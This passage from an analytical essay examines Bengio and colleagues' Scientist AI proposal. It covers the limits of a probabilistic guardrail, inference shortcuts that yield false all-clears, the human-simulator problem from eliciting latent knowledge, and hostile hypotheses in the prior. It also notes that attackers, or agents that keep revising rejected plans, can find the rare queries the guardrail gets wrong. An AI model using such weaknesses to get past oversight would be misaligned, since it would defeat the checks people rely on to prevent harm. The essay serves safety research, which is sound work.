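These theorems concern the worst case. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* points out that exact methods need less than exponential time for certain classes of diagram. Questions about harm may usually be easy too, but some plausibly aren't. For example, determining whether any input makes a long program misbehave is much like the lamp puzzle.

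The posterior for such a question is 0 or 1, because the answer follows from the program. A network that can't compute the answer may do best to return 0.5, which gives a log loss of 0.69 nats (natural-log units). Bengio and colleagues (2026) allow for this by not assuming that the Predictor recognizes everything that follows from its data. Some excess loss therefore comes from the network's inability to compute answers, and the total does not separate it from loss caused by a biased criterion.

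### How much error a small average allows

For a yes-or-no query with posterior p and answer q, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, gives

KL(p ‖ q) ≥ 2(p − q)²

If the average excess log loss over many queries is ε, the average error is therefore at most √(ε/2). An excess of 0.001 nats, for example, keeps the average error below 0.023. But a low average can hide a few large errors, and it does little to rule out small errors that matter a great deal.

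| Posterior | Answer | Excess log loss | Largest share of queries with this error, if the average excess is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 1 in 21 |
| 0.399 | 0.37 | 0.0018 | 56 percent |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 71 percent |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000014 | all |

These shares are upper bounds because they assume that one kind of error accounts for all of the excess loss. Ordinary approximation errors would be more spread out, but a biased criterion could concentrate them.

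In the top row, the network assigns a very low probability to a harm that is as likely as not. One such error in every 1,600 queries would still mean about 6,200 errors in ten million. The third row is the coin example, where the guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds 0.37. Lowering the estimate from 0.399 to 0.37 lets the action pass, and it raises the loss about 900 times less than the error in the top row does.

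The bottom row may matter most for catastrophes, where even a tiny probability is unacceptable. Underestimating a one-in-a-million risk tenfold adds so little loss that a network could make this error on every query and use less than 1 percent of the allowance. But the 2026 guardrail compares log-odds, which this error lowers by 2.3.

Designers can address this by giving questions about rare harms a much larger weight, which doesn't change where the loss is minimized. Trajectory balance also helps, because a network that builds an object ten times too rarely has a loss of (ln 10)², or 5.3, however improbable the object is. But this penalty applies only when training samples the object, which seldom happens if training follows the network's own choices. Bengio and his co-authors have not yet constructed J, so we don't yet know which of these errors it would penalize heavily.

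### Two searches on a budget

Of the two mirror-image networks described earlier, one mostly examines the coin of bias 0.2, on which harm is most likely, and the other mostly examines the coin of bias 0.8. Both return the exact answer with unlimited draws.

With four draws, the first of these networks misses the coin of bias 0.8 with probability 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. Its answer is then a mixture of 0.2 and 0.5, so it can't exceed 0.5, although the exact probability of heads is 0.601. The mirror image misses the coin of bias 0.2 just as often, and then can't return less than 0.5. The average estimates of harm show the difference:

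| Draws per query | Mostly examines the coin of bias 0.2 | Mostly examines the coin of bias 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.496 | 0.386 |
| 100 | 0.402 | 0.398 |
| Unlimited | 0.399 | 0.399 |

With a single draw, the weights cancel out and each network outputs the bias of the coin it drew. The guardrail then wrongly allows the harmful action 10 percent of the time with one network and 60 percent with the other. With four draws, the figures are 34 and 39 percent, and most of these errors come from chance in the draws, which varies from query to query, while few come from the criterion.

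The same can happen in the actual design. If the Explainer favors certain latent statements, averaging over a small sample of them can carry that preference into the answer.

When the loss is above its minimum, a better proposal lowers it, so training does affect the criterion, but it doesn't push the criterion toward the posterior. With many draws, the estimate is most precise if the network samples each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior times the distance between its prediction and the overall average. For the three coins this means proportions of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, while the posterior is 0.112, 0.439 and 0.449. The best proposal samples the coin of bias 0.2 more than twice as often as the posterior would, because that coin's prediction is far from the average, and it needs about a fifth fewer draws than sampling from the posterior to reach the same precision. So even training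 that rewards only accuracy can favor an internal criterion that differs from the posterior, though here the difference is harmless.

### How close trained networks come

The best evidence that excess loss can be low comes from problems small enough to solve exactly. On such problems, prior-data fitted networks nearly reproduced the exact predictions, and Agarwal and colleagues' small transformers closely matched the uncertainty of the exact posterior.

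Agreement about uncertainty is a weaker test than agreement about answers. If the correct probability of heads is 0.601, a predictor that returns 0.399 has exactly the right uncertainty but gives the wrong answer. A low training loss makes frequent reversals of this kind unlikely, but only a direct comparison of probabilities can rule them out.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested general language models with a check that doesn't require knowing the prior. After heads, heads, tails, a Bayesian gives heads a probability of 0.601. If the next toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the following toss rises to 0.668, and if it lands tails, it falls to 0.5. The average of these two, weighted by 0.601 and 0.399, is again 0.601. Any Bayesian who considers the order of the tosses irrelevant passes this test, whatever the prior.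 Falck and colleagues found violations and concluded that the models did not learn from examples in a prompt in a Bayesian way.

Those models are now old, but the largest language model that Balcells and colleagues tested in 2026 also fell short, because its output did not use all the information in its activations. So a low loss on the small problems a network was trained for does not guarantee a low loss elsewhere. For statements in ordinary language, nobody has an exact posterior to compare with.

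### More computing power, margins and abstention

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and his co-authors reply mainly that the errors shrink as computing power grows. The 2026 paper is more cautious. It states its accuracy claims as limits, does not cover corrections for finite computation, and notes that the error rate need not fall steadily toward the limit.

We don't know how fast the excess loss would fall as computing power grows. To lower the ceiling on how often the worst error in the table can occur from one query in 1,600 to one in 1.6 million, the excess loss has to fall a thousandfold. If it fell in inverse proportion to the square root of computing power, this would take a million times as much computing power. The true rate for a Scientist AI could be faster or slower, and the hardness results suggest that for some queries it would be far slower.

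Until then, Bengio and colleagues propose safety margins. If the Predictor's error is at most δ on all but a small share of queries, a guardrail that adds δ to every estimate of harm will block every action it should, except possibly in that small share. A margin of 0.05 works for the network that drops the coin of bias 0.2, because it raises the network's estimate of harm from 0.348 to 0.398, which is above the threshold.

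Using a margin δ requires knowing how large the error can be, and the 2026 paper leaves quantifying it to future work. Pinsker's inequality gives a rough guide. If the average excess loss is ε, the share of queries with an error above δ is at most ε/(2δ²). At an average excess of 0.001, up to 20 percent of queries could fall outside a margin of 0.05, and up to 5 percent outside a margin of 0.1. Such margins are useless for catastrophes, because if the acceptable risk is one in a million, adding 0.05 to every estimate blocks everything. A workable margin would have to multiply the odds of harm by some factor, and log loss does little to limit errors in those odds when the harm is rare.

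They also want the system to abstain when its uncertainty is large. This helps if the network's uncertainty is accurate. But when a network drops the coin of bias 0.2, the standard deviation of the remaining coins' predictions for the next toss falls from 0.20 to 0.15, so the network appears more certain after discarding the hypothesis that would have changed its answer. Methods for estimating a network's error typically calibrate the estimate on cases with known outcomes, which can correct this overconfidence on average but may miss a bias confined to rare cases.

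Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite training there may be rare queries on which the Predictor is overconfident. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when an experiment tests it under new conditions.

### What a tight budget squeezes out

Bengio and colleagues also base a safety argument on limited capacity. The inference machine never has enough capacity for its task, so if it used some for a long-term plan to take control, its predictions would get worse somewhere else, and training would discourage that.

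This pressure makes elaborate hidden planning less likely. But it acts against anything that uses more resources than its added accuracy justifies, and that can include the correct criterion.

Suppose a network has time to average over only two of three coins, and some queries include how common each coin is in the bag the flipped coin came from. To decide which coin to drop, the network could multiply prior by likelihood for all three, but that is most of the computation it has to avoid. Or it could use a shortcut and drop the coin whose bias is farthest from the observed share of heads. If the three coins are equally common, then after heads, heads, tails the shortcut drops the coin of bias 0.2, which also has the lowest posterior probability.

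Now suppose 95 percent of the coins in the bag have a bias of 0.2, and the others make up 2.5 percent each. The exact probability of heads is 0.278, but the shortcut still drops the most common coin, so the network returns 0.652. Its estimate of harm is 0.348 instead of 0.722, so the guardrail allows the action. This error adds 0.29 nats to the expected loss on that query. If only one query in 1,000 involves such a bag, the error raises the average loss by 0.0003. Training will favor the shortcut whenever the computation it saves lowers the loss on the other queries by more than that.

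The earlier argument about learned optimization suggests that, in a large network, the solution that uses the fewest resources may be a general search guided by a proxy. Such a search need not involve any plan to influence the world. Tight limits on resources are therefore evidence against a hidden agenda that requires many of them, but also a reason to expect criteria that use few resources and only approximate the posterior.

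### Acting only when plausible models agree

We could avoid guessing what a network's criterion is by writing the criterion into the program. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a system that does this. It learns to imitate an expert, called the demonstrator, by keeping an explicit posterior over many models of how the expert acts. (Michael Cohen also co-authored both Scientist AI papers.)

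At each step, the program ranks the models by posterior probability. It keeps every model whose posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a number the designers choose. It then takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the program asks the expert with the remaining probability.

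Suppose the three coins are models of an expert who says "heads" with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and their posterior probabilities are again 0.112, 0.439 and 0.449. If α is 0.1, the system keeps all three models. It says "heads" with probability 0.2 and "tails" with probability 0.2, and otherwise asks. If α is 0.2, it drops the least plausible model, and the probabilities become 0.5 for "heads", 0.2 for "tails" and 0.3 for asking.

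A model with a hidden goal can then do little damage as long as the true model stays in the set being considered. It can't make an action more likely than the true model would, and if their predictions differ, the system queries the expert. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of the true model ever dropping out is at most α divided by its prior probability. They also prove that queries become rarer over time, and that events very unlikely under the expert remain unlikely under the imitator.

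They tried the method on a simulated travel agency, where the expert chooses four features of a restaurant for each of three demanding clients. There were 531,441 possible models, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. They ran the simulation 20 times for 32,768 steps each, about 12,300 of which included a request. The system asked the expert an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever left.

The theoretical guarantee on asking is much weaker than this result. It limits the sum of the cubed probability of asking over all steps. If all the models start with equal priors, the limit for the travel agency is about 10⁵⁰, although the sum can't exceed 32,768 in such a run. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on the prior a weakness, and they concede that α is hard to set and that in many settings the true model will not be among the candidates.

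The discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online post presenting the method, describes a case in which a thousand wrong models each make their one mistake on a different occasion, so the system may need about a thousand questions to eliminate them. One author replied that this is unrealistic because most wrong models would fail early and together. Another participant objected that efficient learning algorithms probably run a single hypothesis most of the time, so keeping many could take far more computation. Training several networks separately would take less computation than enumerating models, but networks trained in the same way may share the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

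The 2025 Scientist AI plan includes some of this caution, since its guardrail can reject an action that is dangerous under only some plausible interpretations of a safety rule. But a trained network proposes those interpretations, and the guardrail can't reject an action on the basis of an interpretation that the network fails to propose.

### Ten extra bits

The consensus method requires too many questions if harmful hypotheses have far more prior probability than the true one. Bengio and colleagues expect the prior to count against such hypotheses, since ten extra bits lower a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024 and describing elaborate agency would take many more. They add that including an agent would probably make the theory fit the data less well, which would lower its posterior further.

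The calculation is correct if adding the agent explains nothing. But if the longer theory correctly predicts ten yes-or-no facts to which the shorter one gives even odds, its likelihood is 1,024 times higher and the penalty disappears. That is the right result when there really is a hostile agent.

The discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* raises a harder case, in which adding an agent makes a theory shorter. A complete theory of a set of observations needs both the laws of nature and a description of where in the universe the observations come from, and that description can be long. If the laws also give rise to agents who run simulations and want to mislead AI systems at important moments, "the observations are the ones such an agent would target" might be a shorter description than the location of a particular computer. One participant gave significant probability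 to the harmful hypotheses outweighing the true one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make a penalty of 1,024 irrelevant.

Another participant proposed a prior that gives every theory the same generous allowance for describing where its observations come from, so that an agent would gain nothing from a shorter description. The first participant worried that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior, and the two did not reach agreement. Bengio and colleagues call for more research on this threat.

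Even if the ten-bit argument holds, it does not apply to a shortcut in the network's weights, such as the rule that ignored how common the coins were.

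## Queries that the training loss leaves open

A network can sometimes change its answer to a query with little or no increase in loss, for several unrelated reasons. The query may hardly ever come up in training. It may condition on an event of probability zero, in which case the posterior gives no answer to match. Or it may concern something nobody ever observes, so the data can't determine what its words refer to. A remedy for one of these cases does little for the others, though they are easy to confuse.

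### Questions that training rarely asks

The practical versions of J add up the loss on many queries, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose the posterior gives a harm a probability of 0.5 and the network returns 0.01, an error that costs 1.61 nats. If the query has a weight of one in a billion, the error adds

1.61 × 0.000000001 = 0.00000000161

to the total, or 1.6 billionths of a nat. Even an excess loss of only 0.001 is more than 600,000 times larger.

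Most queries must have weights far smaller than one in a billion, because the weights add up to 1 and there are so many possible queries. With just 100 sensible choices for each of 20 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible queries, and their average weight is 10⁻⁴⁰. In practice, a query's weight is the chance that it is drawn in training. In a trillion draws, a query of weight one in a billion appears about 1,000 times, but one of weight 10⁻¹⁵ will probably never appear.

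The queries with positive weight make up the *support* of the training distribution. In theory, a network minimizes the loss exactly when it gives the posterior's answer to every query in the support, whatever it answers to other queries. But if a training run never draws a particular query, whether that query is in the support makes no difference to the run.

The network can't set its answer to each rare question separately, because the same parameters produce all its answers. Training on common questions therefore also changes the answers to rare ones, usually for the better. Experiments are needed to determine how reliably it improves them.

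Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named the problem *underspecification* in 2020. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) summarizes it as models satisfying a training objective equally well but behaving differently on other kinds of data. In their own experiment, which illustrates the problem, Ginjala and colleagues trained a speech-recognition model further on 460 hours of audiobook recordings six times, starting from identical weights each time. They changed only the random seed, which affects the order of the recordings and which parts of the network are temporarily switched off during training.

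On audiobook recordings held back from training, the six networks' word error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from other sources, they differed by 8.57 points. The network that did best on the audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. Three runs of a larger model showed the same pattern, with a spread of 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

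Ginjala and colleagues then retrained four of the networks without switching any parts off. Most of the variation in their main measure, the gap in accuracy between ethnic groups, remained. The order of the recordings is therefore the most likely cause, though the researchers did not control every source of randomness. The networks' accuracy on unfamiliar speakers thus seems to have depended on something unrelated to speech.

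Training on the same recordings three times instead of once made the networks differ more, while their error on audiobooks stayed the same. Extending the training set to 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's effect on most measures but did not eliminate it.

This evidence comes from one family of English speech models, which nobody trained to match a posterior. But *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) describes the same pattern in medical imaging, where models with similar validation accuracy can differ substantially on other data. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) mentions stress tests that found it in clinical prediction and language understanding. The two small transformers that agreed at 20 steps and disagreed at 50 also show this pattern, and in that case the researchers could calculate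 the exact posterior.

### Giving weight to questions about harm

Bengio and colleagues (2026) respond with a design requirement, an assumption about training, and a proposition they prove from that assumption.

The paper's Requirement 5.17 is that questions about harm receive at least a fixed share, τₛ, of the total training weight. These include the guardrail's questions and every question whose released answer could change the probability of the harmful event. The following table shows why the share matters, using a hypothetical network that gets every such question wrong by 1.61 nats.

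| Share of training weight on questions about harm | Loss added if all the answers are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000000016 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00016 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.16 |

A network with an excess loss of 0.001 could be wrong about every question in the first two rows. In the last row, it could make this error on at most one question in 161, by weight. The requirement therefore works well against a general bias toward reassurance, the pattern Bengio and his co-authors fear most.

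It does much less for any single question. If a billion questions about harm share a tenth of the weight equally, each has a weight of one in ten billion, and a bad error on one of them adds even less to the loss than in the first example. Nearly all of the guardrail's questions will also be new, because each describes the specific situation in which the system is about to release an answer, sometimes with a history of earlier queries. The network has to generalize from the harms covered in training to the one at hand.

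Choosing the questions is also hard. Whether an answer can affect the probability of harm depends on what people will do with it, so designers have to forecast how people will use the answers to decide which questions to include. To be safe, they can include more questions than necessary, but each question then gets a smaller weight.

Bengio and colleagues add a condition to keep the choice of training questions from encoding a preference about the future. If two future events are interchangeable given the prior and the past, like heads and tails on the next toss of a fair coin, the training questions must cover both equally often.

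### From training questions to deployment questions

A low loss limits errors on the questions that training asks, whereas safety depends on the questions that people and programs put to the finished system. Bengio and colleagues write λₙ for the distribution of these deployment queries. Their Assumption 4.13 says that for some margin δₜ that shrinks to zero as training goes on,

λₙ( |Qₜ(y | x) − Pₙ(y | x)| > δₜ ) → 0

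In words, the share of deployment queries on which the Predictor is off by more than δₜ also shrinks to zero.

If the loss fell to zero, the assumption would follow from the properties required of J. The error on each query in the family would vanish, and so would the share of queries with a noticeable error, for any fixed mixture of those queries in deployment. The assumption is therefore mostly that training succeeds, and it gives no rate of convergence.

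Bounding the rate of large errors in deployment would require some limit on how far deployment differs from training. If no query is more than K times as frequent in deployment as in training, the same is true of any group of queries. At an excess loss of 0.001, up to 5 percent of training queries can have an error above 0.1. The limit for deployment is then 50 percent if K is 10, and 100 percent if K is 20, which rules out nothing. If deployment includes queries from outside the support of the training distribution, no finite K exists.

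The mixture of deployment queries may also depend on the Predictor. An attacker who finds the one question in a billion that the guardrail gets wrong can ask it every time. An AI agent that keeps revising a rejected plan until the guardrail accepts it is, in effect, also searching for such errors, though it has no intent to attack. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from the scope of their results. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues had suggested a partial defense, in which the guardrail spends extra time on a suspicious query, generating explanations and test cases to correct its first estimate.

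### Epistemic caution

From the assumption, Bengio and colleagues prove a result about confident mistakes (Proposition 4.14). They choose a small number ρ and count a query as a failure in either of two situations:

- the Predictor's answer is above 1 − ρ/2, but the posterior is below 1 − ρ
- the Predictor's answer is below ρ/2, but the posterior is above ρ

With ρ = 0.1, for example, the Predictor fails if it returns 0.96 where the posterior is 0.85, or 0.04 where the posterior is 0.2. A Predictor has *epistemic caution* if the share of deployment queries with such failures goes to zero as training continues. The proposition follows directly from the assumption, because every failure is an error of more than ρ/2 and the assumption implies that errors of that size become vanishingly rare. The proposition therefore gives no reason beyond the assumption itself to believe that rare queries get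 correct answers.

Epistemic caution also covers fewer errors than its name suggests. The false all-clear from the network that dropped the coin of bias 0.2 is not a failure of epistemic caution, because the network's estimate of 0.348 is not close to 0 or 1. A tenfold underestimate of a one-in-a-million risk is not a failure at ρ = 0.1 either, because the posterior is itself far below ρ. Detecting that error requires a ρ below one in a million, and training may need far longer to reach the same standard at that ρ.

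In his recorded talk, Bengio explained the proponents' clever fix for questions like the coin's. Whether harm will occur is uncertain, but whether the *posterior probability* of harm lies in a given range can be calculated, so the answer is a definite yes or no. For example, someone can ask the Predictor whether the posterior probability of tails is below 0.37. The correct answer is no, and a Predictor that was 97 percent sure of yes would count as a failure.

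This lets the proposition apply to moderate probabilities, but the network must still do the calculation. If it leaves out a coin when estimating the probability of tails, it may leave out the same coin when judging a statement about that probability, and make the same mistake with more confidence. Bengio and colleagues give an informal argument for using such ranges, again assuming that the Predictor converges.

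### Conditions that cannot be true

Someone who knows the three coins might ask for the probability of heads if the coin's bias is 0.35. The natural answer is 0.35, but the prior allows only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. By the definition of conditional probability, the answer q must satisfy

q × P(bias is 0.35) = P(heads, and bias is 0.35)

Both probabilities are zero, so the equation becomes q × 0 = 0, which every value of q from 0 to 1 satisfies. If a question is rarely asked, designers can raise its weight until a wrong answer increases the loss substantially. A higher weight would not help here, because there is no correct answer to compare the network's answer with.

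Bengio and colleagues noted this exception to uniqueness in 2025 and compared it to the principle in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. The 2026 paper states that the posterior for a query is unique whenever the condition and the dataset together have positive prior probability. Its requirement that J have a single minimum must therefore apply only to a family of queries that meets this test.

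The coin example also shows that a condition can be true even if the prior gives it probability zero. The question about a bias of 0.35 has no determinate answer under that prior, even if 0.35 is the coin's true bias. Bengio and colleagues guard against this by requiring the prior to give every causal model in their system positive probability. If the prior gave a bias of 0.35 a probability of even 0.001, the answer to the question would be exactly 0.35.

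The remaining queries have conditions that contradict logic or the dataset. Users can ask them in good faith, because the 2025 plan relies on hypothetical questions. For example, to keep a forecast from fulfilling itself, a user might ask what would happen if someone deleted the system's answer before anyone read it. Bengio and colleagues note that if this scenario conflicts with the training data, every answer becomes valid again. They suggest that a second copy of the system check whether releasing the answer could do harm. The 2026 design makes the conflict less likely because it treats released answers as future events that can't have caused anything in the dataset, so the dataset has no record of them that a hypothetical could contradict.

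For the remaining cases, the 2025 remedy is to have the guardrail detect an impossible condition and reject the query. Exact detection is impractical in general. In the earlier lamp puzzle, for example, asking whether the first switch is on, given that the lamp is lit, has no answer if no setting lights the lamp. Finding out whether any setting does is NP-hard. The Predictor also never returns exactly zero, so a guardrail that relies on it must treat a condition as impossible when its estimated probability falls below some threshold.

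Another reason Bengio and colleagues favor a threshold is that answers become unstable when the condition is very improbable. Suppose the condition has a probability of one in a million, and the correct probability of the event given the condition is 0.5. The joint probability of the condition and the event is then 0.5 in a million. A system that estimates it as 0.1 in a million is off by only 0.4 in a million, but dividing by the probability of the condition gives an answer of 0.1 instead of 0.5.

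However, a plain probability threshold would reject many sensible questions, because any detailed description is improbable. Each sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of less than one in a million, yet none is contradictory. The guardrail's own questions describe a whole situation, so they would fall far below the threshold. A usable filter would have to compare a condition with alternatives described in equal detail, and Bengio and colleagues do not work out such a rule. Where doing nothing is safe, rejecting too many questions is a safer mistake than rejecting too few.

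### Variables that nobody observes

Suppose some valves in a factory are unsafe, and the only data are records of whether each valve's alarm has sounded. A model explains the alarms using a latent variable with the values "unsafe" and "safe". The table compares a model in which these labels have their intended meanings with one in which they are swapped.

| | Intended meanings | Swapped meanings |
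|---|---|---|
| Probability of "unsafe" | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Probability of an alarm if "unsafe" | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Probability of an alarm if "safe" | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Overall probability of an alarm | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Probability of "unsafe" after an alarm | 0.659 | 0.341 |

The overall probability of an alarm is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 in one model and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 in the other. These are the same two products in a different order, so both models have the same loss on any record of alarms, however long. Giving each valve ten alarms would help to sort the valves into two groups, but it would not show which group is unsafe. After an alarm, a guardrail that blocks the use of a valve when its probability of being unsafe is above 0.37 would block it under one model and allow it under the other.

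A J that meets the proponents' requirement would penalize the swapped model, because the posterior probability of "unsafe" is one of its targets. But whoever builds J must first obtain that probability. If the prior treats the two meanings alike, the alarms never favor either, and the exact posterior is the average of 0.659 and 0.341, which is 0.5, whether or not the alarm sounds. A guardrail that uses this posterior is cautious but useless, because it blocks every valve.

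A little direct evidence changes this. Suppose an inspector opens one valve whose alarm is silent and records that it is safe. The probability of that record is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 under the intended model and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 under the swapped model. The posterior probability of the intended meanings rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and the estimate for another valve whose alarm has sounded rises to 0.64. So when a latent variable can sometimes be inspected, a few inspections can settle what it means. The difficult cases are variables that cannot be inspected, and Bengio and colleagues list people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs among them.

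They also acknowledge that their framework contains causal models that no data can distinguish. They give a harmless example in which one model has the mass in kilograms determine the mass in pounds, and the other has the reverse.

### Reporting what a person would say

People would probably notice a swapped label. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a subtler error in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which is where the diamond and camera example comes from. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the two outcomes they contrasted. A "direct translator" reports what the network internally represents, and a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. As long as the camera shows the vault correctly, both give the same answers and so have the same loss. If a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, the direct translator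 reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the one the system itself considers most probable. They study training in which an evaluator marks each answer against the evaluator's own best guess. A system that learns to give that best guess is an *evaluation simulator*, which generalizes Christiano's human simulator.

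They prove two results about it. The first is that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every system that does as well as possible is an evaluation simulator. Suppose an engineer labels computer programs as correct or faulty and always overlooks one kind of bug, which occurs in 1 percent of the programs. A system that reports the truth agrees with 99 percent of the labels, while one that predicts the engineer's labels agrees with all of them.

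The other result concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that doesn't favor any one of the systems that do equally well in training may still produce the evaluation simulator. The theorem shows that this is possible, not how likely it is. Real training does favor some networks, since it finds them more easily than others, and a method that inspects the network's internals could also favor the honest one. But a loss that depends only on answers doesn't by itself favor one network over another that gives the same answers in training.

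Friedl and colleagues state that their results also hold for systems that are not agents, such as Scientist AI. The results do not apply to an ideal J, because its target is the posterior rather than somebody's judgment. With a practical J, the procedure that sorts the records into claims and facts serves as a kind of evaluator. Bengio and colleagues expect this procedure to make rare errors and recommend checking data quality. If the errors follow a pattern, such as accepting faulty readings from one type of instrument, a network that learns the pattern will predict the entries marked as facts better than one that reports the truth. The errors would also affect the posterior, because it is conditioned on every such entry being true.

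### What "x is true" refers to

The proponents base their reply on how the dataset separates claims from facts. Whenever the Explainer explains the record "someone wrote x", it must propose "x is true", so training makes the Predictor assign a probability to x as well as to someone having written it. Users can then ask about x itself, without the wording that marks a claim.

This works only if "x is true" comes to mean that x is true, and two assumptions are meant to ensure this. Assumption 4.10 is that, with enough data, facts about the world will be central to how the most probable causal models explain what people say. Bengio and colleagues argue that beliefs generally have causes in the world, and that a single fact can explain claims in many different places.

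For example, suppose 20 sources all report that a chemical compound has a certain property. A theory that treats each report as a separate toss of a fair coin gives this agreement a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A theory with one underlying fact, which has a 50 percent chance of being true and which each source reports correctly 90 percent of the time, gives it a probability of 0.5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.061. This is about 64,000 times higher, so the theory with the fact can be almost 16 bits longer before the prior cancels its advantage.

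But a theory in which the sources agree because of a widespread belief that the compound has the property gives the same 0.061. Their agreement is evidence for some common cause, but it doesn't show that the cause is the property itself. Only other evidence can separate the two explanations, such as a laboratory measurement, which depends on the property and not on what people believe.

Assumption 4.11 is that with enough data and computation the Predictor will understand its statements adequately. It need not settle every ambiguity, but it must not confidently exclude the intended reading unless the data justify doing so. Bengio and colleagues cite the linguistic skill of existing language models as support, but concede that this skill alone does not guarantee that a latent statement refers to the right thing. They also argue from what they call *semantic anchoring*. The words of x appear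 in translations, paraphrases, contradictions, measurements and claims by many authors, and a single meaning that fits all of these is the shortest way to account for them. A hidden second meaning would take extra bits to describe, which only a better fit to the data could justify.

This is a good argument against the swapped valves. In a large body of text, "unsafe" is connected with leaks, injuries and repairs, some of which leave direct measurements. The argument also has some force against the human simulator. Language has a separate expression for "most people believe x", and the record contains many cases in which most people believed something that turned out to be false. A network that gave "x" and "most people believe x" the same meaning would fit those cases badly. The argument is weakest where people share an error that no measurement has yet exposed, because the fact and the belief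 then predict the same records. A safety system would be most useful in these cases.

Bengio and colleagues describe both assumptions as premises for experiments to check, and propose several tests:

- reading samples of the Explainer's statements, to see whether facts do the explaining
- comparing the Predictor's answers about x with its answers about whether someone would claim x
- checking that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and that they respect contradiction and entailment
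- asking about facts in fields where the training data contain mostly claims

Some of these tests would miss the failures described above. A model that swapped "safe" and "unsafe" everywhere would pass any paraphrase test, and its probabilities for the two words would still add up to 1. Comparing facts with claims is better suited to finding a human simulator, which would give nearly the same number for "x is true" and "an expert would say x" even where experts are wrong. However, testers can use this comparison only on expert errors that somebody has already discovered.

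When an audience member at his talk asked which part of the program would be hardest, Bengio named this problem. He said he had arguments that the meanings of latent statements would not drift, but he could not completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the meanings match those of a normal language model. That test would expose a swapped label, but it would be poor at detecting a human simulator, because a normal language model learned from what people write and may have the same fault.

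Bengio and colleagues reply that scattered drift does little harm, because when a statement's meaning is uncertain, the Predictor's uncertainty should rise and the guardrail should block more. They argue that only drift coordinated toward a particular harm would be dangerous, and they expect that to be rare. But drift toward what people would say could be coordinated even if nothing aimed it at harm, since everyone who looks at the same misleading camera makes the same mistake.

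## The fallback argument that dangerous predictors are rare

Coordinated drift in meaning is one case of a more general danger, a Predictor above the minimum loss whose errors all favor the same harm. Without examining the network's internals, Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that such Predictors are a tiny fraction of all Predictors with the same loss, and that nothing in training selects for them. Proponents can fall back on this argument if the bold conclusion about internal criteria fails, but it is also the paper's central theorem. It covers every step of training, whereas the limit result guarantees safety only after the Predictor has converged.

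Bengio gave an early version of the argument in his recorded talk, using the game of Go. Suppose only one move in 100 is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and a game takes about 100 moves. Random play then wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio proposed using the negative logarithm of this probability, here about 664 bits, as a score for how agentic a system is. A smaller fraction of Predictors reach a higher score by chance.

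Yet computer programs regularly win at Go, because training rewards winning, which leads them to strategies that random play would never find. The safety argument therefore requires both that dangerous Predictors are rare and that training does not lead to them. In April 2026, Bengio told Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, that he had found conditions sufficient for a "vanishingly small probability that something bad will happen". He meant harm that an AI causes of its own accord, not misuse by people.

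### What makes a Predictor dangerous

A Predictor's residual risk a(Q) is the amount by which deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of the harmful event H. The Predictor is *dangerous* if a(Q) exceeds the ceiling A_safe. Suppose H has a probability of one in a million if the system never answers, and A_safe is ln 2, or about 0.69. A Predictor is then dangerous if deploying it raises that probability above about two in a million.

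This definition depends only on effects. A Predictor with a hidden aim and one with a careless shortcut are equally dangerous if they raise the risk equally, so the theorem does not depend on the difference between them. But Bengio and colleagues restrict the argument to harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause, which require either many false all-clears or very large errors. The argument offers much less protection against a harm that one modest error could cause.

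### Training that ignores consequences

The design forbids training on the effects of the Predictor's answers. The 2026 paper formalizes this rule as *consequence-invariance*. A shuffle σ rearranges possible futures but leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. For example, σ could swap heads and tails on tomorrow's toss of a fair coin. Training is consequence-invariant if every Predictor Q has the same loss as its shuffled version σQ, and if a training step from σQ to σQ′ is always as probable as one from Q to Q′.

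Suppose a training run favored Predictors whose published answers made heads more likely. The run would not favor their shuffled versions, which would make tails more likely, so it would fail the test. The true posterior passes because it assigns equal probability to futures that are interchangeable given the prior and the past.

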